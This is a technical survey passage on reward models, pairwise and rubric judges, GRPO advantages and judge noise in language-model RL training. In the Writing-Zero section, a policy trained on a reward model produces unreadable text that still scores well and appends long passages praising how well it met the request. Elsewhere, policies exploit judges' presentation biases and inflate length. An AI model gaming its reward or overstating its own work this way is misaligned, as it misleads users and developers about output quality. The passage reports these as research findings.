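A rubric works best when someone can say in advance what a good answer contains. That is hard for prose, since a story can have a clear plot, distinct characters and varied sentences and still be dull. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing two pieces of writing matches human judgement better than marking each one separately. On this view, a judge should assess an answer as a whole, because its quality depends on how the parts work together. Gunjal and colleagues' results support this a little, since their policies did best when the judge read the whole rubric but gave a single mark.

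Whole-answer scoring also works for a wider range of requests than the other three approaches. It needs prompts and a judge but no reference answers or criteria, so developers can apply it to almost any request.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

The reward models used in RLHF score whole answers. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects their scores to those choices:

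P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it the most.

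Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every answer's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted by itself. This is harmless under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. A more serious limitation is that the formula puts all answers on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences.

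### Learning to plan from a single score

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used a reward model to train policies to reason before answering ordinary requests, because reasoning learned from mathematics alone had carried over poorly to chat. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a response. The reward model scores only the response, and nobody specifies what good reasoning looks like.

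The policies first imitated about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which included simulated reasoning. They then trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts from real conversations. For each policy, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a matching one that answered without reasoning. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
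|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 |

Training against the reward model added 15 to 25 points even without reasoning, so it accounts for most of the improvement. After training, the policies that reasoned scored 3 to 8 points higher than those that did not, though for the first two models in the table, this lead was larger before reinforcement learning. On a creative writing benchmark, reasoning helped three of the four models but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84.2 to 80.9.

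Language models graded these benchmarks and may share the reward model's biases. However, human evaluators also preferred the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B to its non-reasoning counterpart on one of the chat benchmarks. Training with only a single score per response also led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list the constraints in a request before planning its response, and to go back and revise earlier parts of the plan.

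The result depended heavily on the reward model. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 14.8 on the chat benchmarks with the weaker ArmoRM, but 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork, the default reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other abilities, but the policy trained with the newer Skywork model scored 47.7 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.7 for the older version. Training with a reward model that is better at ranking chat responses evidently does not preserve abilities that those responses rarely require.

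### Judges that reason and compare

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a winner. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists two advantages of such a judge over a reward model that outputs only a number: people can read its reasons, and developers can improve its verdicts by using more computation, for instance by letting it reason longer or taking a majority vote over several attempts.

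Such a judge can score one answer at a time, compare two, or rank a whole group. Comparing two is often easiest. Scoring a story 7 out of 10 requires using the same scale for every story, while a judge comparing two stories written to the same prompt only needs to notice which is better, and can use each to see what the other could have done. This fits Motwani and colleagues' finding that comparisons helped much more than absolute scores for stories, though not for health advice. Ranking a whole group at once is quicker than comparing pairs, but an answer's score may then depend on which other answers are in the group.

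Comparing two answers does not give a judge knowledge it lacks. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two long answers to each question, one with access to a source document and one without. A judge was right if it picked the answer written with the document. Across general, scientific and medical questions, GPT-4o was right an average of 54.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 58.3% and Skywork's reward model 49.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

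Giving GPT-4o tools to look up evidence raised its accuracy to 62.8%. A 7-billion-parameter judge that Hu and colleagues trained to use such tools reached 91.3%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the training pairs came from the same procedure as the test pairs, and the judge may have learned to recognize answers written with a document at hand. On two established benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% of an earlier judge without tools.

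### The cost of comparing every pair

Training needs a reward for each answer, but a comparison only gives a winner. Motwani and colleagues compare every pair of answers and reward each answer by its share of wins. This is thorough but takes a lot of computation. A group of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 8 answers to 16 raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120, and a generative judge writes out its reasoning for each one.

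Developers can compare only some of the pairs. For n answers, a knockout tournament needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and comparing each answer with one common opponent needs about n. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses tournaments within each group of answers for long-form writing, with independent scores and win rates over all pairs as baselines. Song and colleagues point out that earlier work had not measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose.

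Their solution uses comparisons only to train the judge. For each pair in a preference dataset, the judge scores the preferred and the rejected answer separately, several times each. In one version, each score for the preferred answer earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that it exceeds. If the rejected answer gets scores of 6, 4, 6 and 7, a score of 8 for the preferred answer earns 1, a 7 earns 0.75, and a 5 earns 0.25. The trained judge scores each answer by itself, so eight answers need only eight assessments.

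This judge beat earlier single-answer judges by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the best pairwise ones. Song and colleagues also report that policies trained with it did better than policies trained with pairwise judges. If that holds more widely, a judge can get much of the benefit of comparison during its own training, and developers don't need to run comparisons again at every step of the policy's training.

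### Writing-Zero: a random opponent from the group

Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, built a pairwise judge for Chinese creative writing. It reads two responses, writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques both responses against them, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The team first trained Qwen3-32B-Base to imitate 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs with known preferences. The reward was 1 if the judge scored the preferred response at least two points higher, and −1 if it scored that response lower. A smaller lead for the preferred response received part of the reward. For example, scores of 7.0 for the preferred response and 6.5 for the other gave a reward of 0.25.

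To train the policy, the software picks one response at random from each group as the opponent, and the judge compares the others with it. A response gets 1 if it beats the opponent and −1 otherwise, and the algorithm uses these numbers directly as advantages. If the opponent is unusually good or bad, nearly all the responses get the same number, so the software skips the prompt when 13 or more of 16 do. Jia and colleagues considered using a strong response from an earlier step as the opponent, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon produce better responses.

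They compared the resulting model, Writing-Zero, with one trained by GRPO on an ordinary reward model:

| Training | In-house writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B-Base) | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Reward model with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Writing-Zero | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The benchmarks give different results because the policy trained on the reward model ended up producing largely unreadable text, which WritingBench still scored highly. The in-house test uses a separate reward model whose scores follow human judgements closely. The policy also added long passages explaining how well it had met the request. These averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

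The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model that it outperformed in training. It picked the preferred response in 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday pairs, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. As with the verifiers for mathematics, accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of usefulness in training. This may be because the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes more easily. But the two runs also used different algorithms, which may explain some of the judge's advantage.

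Human evaluators found smaller gains. Jia and colleagues applied the same training to a model that had already learned to write from examples. On 166 prompts, evaluators judged the result better than its starting model 47 times, worse 13 times, and about the same 106 times. They judged it better than a version trained with the reward model 28 times, worse 18 times, and about the same 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

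### Step 3.5 Flash: a fixed opponent

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how StepFun, a Chinese company, combines several kinds of reward. The model, released in February 2026, has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token.

StepFun uses checkable rewards wherever possible. Programs check logic puzzles, instructions with testable constraints, and code. For science and mathematics, the open model gpt-oss-120b compares the final answer with a reference and then checks the reasoning. It marks an answer wrong if any sub-question is wrong, so it gives no partial credit, unlike StructVRM. In a test over 450 training steps, this verifier improved results by an average of 2.0% over a rule-based checker.

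For requests without a checkable answer, a generative judge compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. The policy's response can be judged better than the reference, so matching it earns no special credit. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a smaller model that also handles images, says that its references came from the company's strongest internal models.

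After reasoning about the two responses, the judge gives a confidence score for the policy's response winning. This score is converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. A penalty for excessive length lowers the confidence before the conversion. For example, a confidence of 1.2 on the scale of the formula above gives a win rate of 0.77. A length penalty of 0.5 would lower the confidence to 0.7 and the reward to 0.67.

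Some faults override the comparison. A response gets no reward if it contains invented citations, makes overconfident claims or mixes languages inappropriately.

StepFun also trained the judge to reason soundly, using a second model, MetaRM, to lower the judge's reward when it picked the right response for a bad reason. Over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. This supports training judges on their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a pairwise judge is better than an ordinary reward model.

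Using a fixed opponent reduces the number of comparisons. In each round, StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts, which takes 4,096 comparisons with the reference. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would take 14,336. The drawback, which worried Jia and colleagues, is that the reward becomes less sensitive to improvement as the policy starts to beat the reference consistently. When the policy is about as good as the reference, raising the confidence from 0 to 1 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Once the policy usually wins, raising the confidence from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. A strong reference delays this problem, and developers can replace the reference when the policy catches up.

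### When the reward depends on the rest of the group

Unlike rewards from comparisons with a fixed opponent, win rates within a group and bonuses for differing from the rest of the group depend on which other responses the policy produces. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (November 2026), Gao, Shi and colleagues proved that GRPO treats these group-dependent rewards differently from how most developers intend.

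GRPO subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise. This doesn't change the aim of training if each reward depends only on its own answer. But if an answer also affects the rewards of others, it affects the average that GRPO subtracts. Gao and colleagues show that, on average, the update credits an answer y with

own(y) + α · ext(y)

own(y) is the answer's own expected reward, and ext(y) is the total expected reward of the other answers in the group when y is among them. α should be +1 to raise the group's average reward. Under GRPO it is −1/(K − 1), where K is the size of the group, so an answer loses credit for raising the others' rewards.

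A bonus for diversity shows the effect most clearly. Suppose a group has two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples if they are completely different. Two different answers get 2.4 each, and two identical ones get 0.8 each. The two rewards within each pair are equal, so every advantage is zero and GRPO treats a varied pair the same as a repeated one. In a larger group of K answers, a simple bonus for differing from each of the other answers keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is a third for four answers, three-sevenths for eight, and always less than half.

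Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. They tested it with a reward that multiplied a reward model's score by a measure of diversity, then drew ten answers to each of 400 open-ended prompts:

| Training | Group size | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.33 | 7.58 |
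| GRPO | 2 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced better single answers but much less variety. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the policy trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. These tests used a version of GRPO that did not divide by the standard deviation, but with two answers that division makes no difference, because it preserves only which reward is larger.

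The result is less troubling for win rates. If four answers all play each other without ties, their win rates always add up to 2, so one can rise only if another falls. The developer wants a tournament here. GRPO makes the win rate count slightly more, by a factor of K/(K − 1), while Team-GRPO would cancel the win rate completely because the group's total can't change. Because the average win rate stays at one half however much the policy improves, developers need an outside opponent or test to measure progress.

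### Hidden reasons and missing criteria

A common objection to scoring whole answers is that a single score doesn't show what caused it. If a reward model gives a story 3.1, nobody can tell whether the plot or the prose lowered the score. If a policy starts to earn high scores for bad responses, developers have to guess which feature of the responses raised the scores. Song and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of ordinary reward models. A rubric with a separate verdict for each criterion would at least show which ones the responses met.

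Defenders of whole-answer scoring can reply that a rubric's scores don't reflect qualities missing from its criteria. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a single criterion, the decline in story quality showed up only when another model compared whole stories.

Generative judges write down their reasons, but these don't always reliably explain the score. A judge can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, which is why StepFun needed MetaRM.

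The objection is strongest where people already know which faults matter, because they can check for those faults directly. StepFun's own system does this by grading research reports with rubrics. It also has a rule against invented citations, which a response must in effect satisfy before the judge's overall preference counts.

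## How inconsistent judges are, and how that becomes training noise

Rubrics and whole-answer scoring both use a language model as the judge, where RLVR uses a program. The program gives the same answer the same score every time. But the score from a judge may change when the judge scores the same answer again, when the answer presents the same content in a different order, or when a developer switches to another model. These inconsistencies differ in size and in how they affect training.

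### Asking the same judge again

Studies differ widely on how often a judge repeats its own verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-20b to mark rubric items on mathematics solutions. When it marked ten fixed solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 ArenaHard prompts, then ran the identical comparison again. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, even at temperature zero. That setting is meant to make a model always pick its most probable next word, but the output of models running on a provider's servers can still vary.

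Much of the gap comes from what each judge had to decide. For one of Xie and colleagues' rubric items, the judge checks whether a solution correctly expands a product of two brackets, which it can see directly in the text. Under ArenaHard's instructions, the judge weighs helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, and two good answers may come out almost level. Yorke scored each comparison from −2 to 2 and averaged the verdicts for the two orders of presentation. On a rerun, 43.4% of outcomes changed when this average was zero, but only about 5% changed when one answer was ahead by 1.5 or more.

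The two figures also measure different things. The 98.3% applies to single items, and the solutions that Xie and colleagues checked against human annotators averaged 6.6 items each. If items changed independently, two readings of a whole rubric would match on every item only about 89% of the time. Ten solutions is also a small sample.

When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without its usual reasoning first, and dropped some related instructions, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But in the simplest version of this setup, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes, so the judge became more consistent partly because it distinguished fewer answers. That tradeoff would be bad for training, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of tied answers.

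The overall ArenaHard score moved by only about one point between reruns. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. A developer comparing two models can therefore rely on the overall score. But GRPO computes advantages separately for each prompt, so it uses the individual verdicts rather than the overall score.

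### Changing the order, the wording or the question

Rerunning a judge on the same input can miss most of its inconsistency. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They made 55 versions of each plan that kept its facts and quality but changed the presentation, such as the order in which it discussed the travellers. Three judges scored every version at temperature zero and scored each unchanged plan five more times.

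Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every repeat, but changing only the order of the travellers raised its score for one plan from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orderings of the travellers in that plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance of the scores averaged 1.10 across versions and 0.42 across repeats. Averaging repeated scores for each plan would therefore remove less than half of the inconsistency, and none of Gemini's.

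Zheng and colleagues trace part of the judges' inconsistency to unstated weights. To give a plan one score, a judge has to weight each traveller's satisfaction, and those weights may shift with how the plan is presented. If one traveller's satisfaction is 0.9 and another's is 0.3, equal weights give a score of 0.60, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.66. If both were at 0.6, changing the weights would not change the score.

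They compared several ways of scoring the same plans with Gemini-3-Flash. The table gives the variance across versions of a plan:

| Scoring method | Two travellers | Eight travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Fixed rubric with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| One score per traveller, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| One score per traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

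Breaking a judgement into parts does not always make it more consistent. With two travellers, the overall score varied least. The checklist varied most in both cases, because a small change of wording can change an item's verdict from yes to no and remove all its credit. Fixed weights had an advantage only in the larger groups.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a policy with a reward that sets each traveller's weight from the request, before the judge sees any plan. On a test of group travel planning, the policy scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for a policy trained on overall scores and 6.17 before reinforcement learning. The fixed weights probably explain only part of this gain. The new reward also checked facts with software tools, and in the earlier experiment shifting weights had accounted for 2% to 7% of the variance in scores.

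When a judge compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each and had them compare every pair in both orders. The most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when six different models had written the answers, and on 25.0% when one model had written all six. For GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the figures were 16.4% and 50.2%. GRPO creates the harder case, since all the answers in a group come from the same policy.

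People were also inconsistent, on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Different people read the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people. Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16.1%, which supports using rubrics, though most of the inconsistency remained.

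Even the choice between scores and comparisons can change a judge's ranking. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its comparisons in 23.32% of pairs. Some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale, since they counted a conflict when two answers had equal scores but one won the comparison. Their remedy uses a 100-point scale and averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. On a five-point scale, for example, a judge might give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. It would normally output 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. The remedy reduced conflicts to 14.89%.

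The comparisons also contradicted one another. In 15.22% of sets of five answers, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, or called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Most of these contradictions involved ties, and the usual procedure adds ties by recording one whenever the two orders give different verdicts. Adding the judge's probabilities from both orders instead reduced the figure to 4.40%. The effect on trained models was smaller. When Wang and colleagues used the finer scores to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimization, the policies' length-adjusted win rates were 1.4 and 1.7 points higher than those of policies trained with five-point scores.

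### Changing the judge

Two different judges disagree more than one judge does across repeated runs. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the overall score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as when rerunning GPT-4.1. Cohen's kappa was 0.435 between the two judges and 0.763 between runs of GPT-4.1.

Judges sometimes disagree only because one is stricter than another. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models scored one another's answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99. Adding questions to a benchmark evens out differences in difficulty and lucky answers, but it doesn't even out a judge's strictness, which affects every question. With one judge and one answer per question, differences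 between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

A judge's strictness is much less harmful in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it. This works only if one judge scores the whole group. If half the answers went to a lenient judge and half to a strict one, the difference in strictness would look like a difference in quality. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges to make benchmarks fairer at no extra cost, but a developer who did this in GRPO would have to keep the same judge for all the answers to a prompt.

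The differences that do affect training are those in how judges rank answers to the same prompt. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, measured their effect directly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and rubrics five times, changing only the judge. They tested the policies on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench, first with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and then, for most of them, with GLM-5.3-Flash. They also measured the length of the answers to 1,000 of the prompts:

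| Judge in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | – | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 42.9% |

With the same rubrics, training with the weakest judge instead of the best lowered the score by 0.043, about half of the best judge's improvement over the untrained model. This qualifies Gunjal and colleagues' claim that rubrics make the result depend less on the judge. When a second model graded the policies, the choice of judge still mattered, but the order at the top changed. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge had tied for first when GPT-4o-mini graded it, but fell well behind the policy trained with DeepSeek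 when the second model did.

The judges also had very different effects on answer length. Almost every answer from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters. In the test on 1,000 prompts, which cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, this policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. It did much better in the full test, which allowed 8,192 tokens, so the low score probably reflects unfinished answers. For the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty mostly fixed the problem. The average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) shortened the answers to 1,629 characters and left the score almost unchanged at 0.295, so the extra length had not improved the score on this test.

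The choice of judge seems to matter less when a program also checks the final answer. Xie and colleagues combined such a check with rubric scores for each step of a mathematics solution. They trained policies with three different judges, and these averaged 70.9%, 71.0% and 72.5% on six benchmarks. The policy trained with the smallest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 71.0%.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

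A judge that gave every answer 5 out of 10 would be perfectly consistent but useless for training. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people. The people agreed closely with each other, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

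Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. That excess would cancel out in GRPO if it were the same for every answer, but the low correlation suggests that the judge also ranked many answers wrongly. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a very weak model, so stronger judges should do better. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, though, and repeating a judgement cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Xie and colleagues' judge agreed with itself on 98.3% of rubric items but with human annotators on 89.3%.

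### How errors change the advantages

Zheng and colleagues write the score that a judge gives answer j as its true quality plus an error:

r̂_j = r_j + ξ_j

GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the update depends on

r̂_j − mean(r̂) = (r_j − mean(r)) + (ξ_j − mean(ξ))

The first part is the real difference between the answer and its group, and the second is noise. An error that is the same for every answer disappears from the second part, which is why strictness cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the typical sizes of the two:

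SNR = variance of true quality within the group / variance of the judge's error

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that an answer one standard deviation better than its group's average gets a positive advantage is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Here G is the number of answers, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term 1 − 1/G appears because each answer's error is also part of the average that GRPO subtracts. For a group of eight and a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives:

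| Standard deviation of true quality | SNR | Probability of a positive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 58% |

The judge is equally noisy in every row, but the answers become more alike, and by the last row its verdict is not much better than a coin toss. A judge that works well early in training may therefore become unreliable later if the policy settles on one way of answering. For the same reason, a single reliability figure is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training unless the test answers are as similar as those in a GRPO group. The answers in Feng and colleagues' harder set are nearly that similar.

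The formula assumes random errors, which suits variation between reruns. These errors differ from prompt to prompt, so they partly cancel over a long run and mostly slow learning down. Errors caused by presentation can be exploited, because the policy controls how its answers are presented. If a judge regularly gives higher scores to plans that discuss a certain kind of traveller first, the policy can learn to write them that way.

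### Why GRPO magnifies small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation makes noise more harmful when the answers are nearly equal. Suppose a judge gives four equally good answers scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. The mean is 0.70, and the standard deviation is

√((0² + 0.01² + 0² + 0.01²) / 4) = 0.0071

The advantages are therefore 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.50, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 would produce the same advantages, although those answers differ greatly in quality. A random variation of 0.01 in the judge's score affects the policy as much as a real difference of 0.40. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but adding 0.0001 here would only reduce 1.41 to 1.39.

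*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why right-or-wrong rewards avoid this. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the scale of an update by a factor of at most 1.51 from one prompt to another. The standard deviation of fractional rewards isn't limited to such a narrow range.

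Li and colleagues give an example from film recommendations, where a film's reward can be the share of people who suggested it in reply to a request. If one list in a group of eight contains a film that one person in 40 suggested, and the other lists score zero, that list gets a reward of 0.025 and an advantage of +2.65. If all 40 people had suggested the film, the reward would be 1 but the advantage would be the same. One model trained on this reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another trained normally once they controlled the length of its lists, and it did about as well as with rewards of 0 or 1. They therefore treat the amplification as a worst case.

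Developers can leave out the division, or divide by a standard deviation calculated over many prompts. They can also drop prompts whose scores barely differ, as RLPR does. Rounding to one decimal place works less well, because it would turn all four scores above into 0.7 but would also turn 0.74 and 0.76 into 0.7 and 0.8. Methods like TrustJudge's produce finer scores and so fewer exact ties. The extra detail is useful when it reflects quality, but GRPO amplifies it just as much when it doesn't.

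### When averaging over criteria helps

A rubric can reduce noise because it combines several verdicts. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* shows by how much. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the variance of the error in the total reward is

τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

M_eff, the effective number of criteria, equals the actual number when all the weights are equal and is smaller when a few dominate. The rubric for treating a burn had weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, so M_eff is 12²/42, or about 3.4. The error in the total therefore has a standard deviation a little over half that of the error in a single verdict.

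This calculation fails if the errors on different criteria are correlated. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total is then 0.55τ² instead of 0.1τ², and adding more criteria could not bring it below 0.5τ². Errors are likely to be correlated when a judge marks every criterion in one reading, or when a confident tone makes an answer seem right on all of them. A judge that misunderstands the subject may also make the same mistake throughout.

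Averaging across criteria can also shrink the difference between two answers' rewards. If the answers differ on only one of ten equal criteria, their rewards differ by 0.1, while independent noise falls only to about a third of the noise in a single verdict, so the judge would separate them better by scoring that criterion alone. Averaging helps most when the better answer is better on many criteria. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a judge probably makes few mistakes on criteria that every answer clearly meets.

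### Combining judges

Feng and colleagues found that using several judges instead of one reduced inconsistency only slightly on answers from a single model. A panel of three strong judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member, and a panel of weaker judges did so on 40.0%, compared with 41.5% for its best member. Having copies of one model debate before deciding was less dependable, raising inconsistency from 38.6% to 65.1% for a small Qwen model but lowering it from 64.9% to 51.8% for a larger one.

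Averaging two judges did not help in Liu and colleagues' training experiments either. The policy trained with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge scored 0.296, and the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338. A policy trained on the plain average of the two judges scored 0.307. Liu and colleagues then tried two changes, together called RaRE.

The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the software reads the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each rating k. It uses these to calculate the expected rating E, its variance V and a weight c:

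E = Σ k · p(k),  V = Σ (k − E)² · p(k),  c = 1 / (1 + V)

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a score of 4, so E = 4, V = 0 and c = 1. The other splits its probability equally between 2 and 4, so E = 3, V = 1 and c = 0.5. The weighted average is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Dividing the weighted average by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

The second change drops disputed answers. If an answer's two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the software replaces its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. For the medical questions, the limit was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points.

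The results on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as grader, were:

| Judges | How the reward combined them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |
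| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The two changes together beat the best single judge by 0.025. With the second pair of judges, neither change worked without the other, so both seem necessary there. The combination also scored highest when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers (0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge), so the overlap between judge and grader does not explain the gain. On GPQA Diamond, the combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

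The method was very sensitive to its settings. In a test of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a limit of 30% dropped 5% of the answers and raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330. A limit of 35% dropped 2% and lowered the score to 0.273. It is unclear why dropping 2% would hurt when dropping 5% helped. A different formula for confidence, based on the probability of the most likely rating, reduced the best combination's score on these prompts from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's score. These swings suggest that results vary considerably between training runs, and Liu and colleagues repeated their runs only for GPQA Diamond. The advantage of 0.025 on HealthBench may therefore be partly luck.

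In their later runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of the dropped answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore a difference in strictness, which GRPO would partly cancel anyway. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing ratings might keep the filter from dropping some useful answers.

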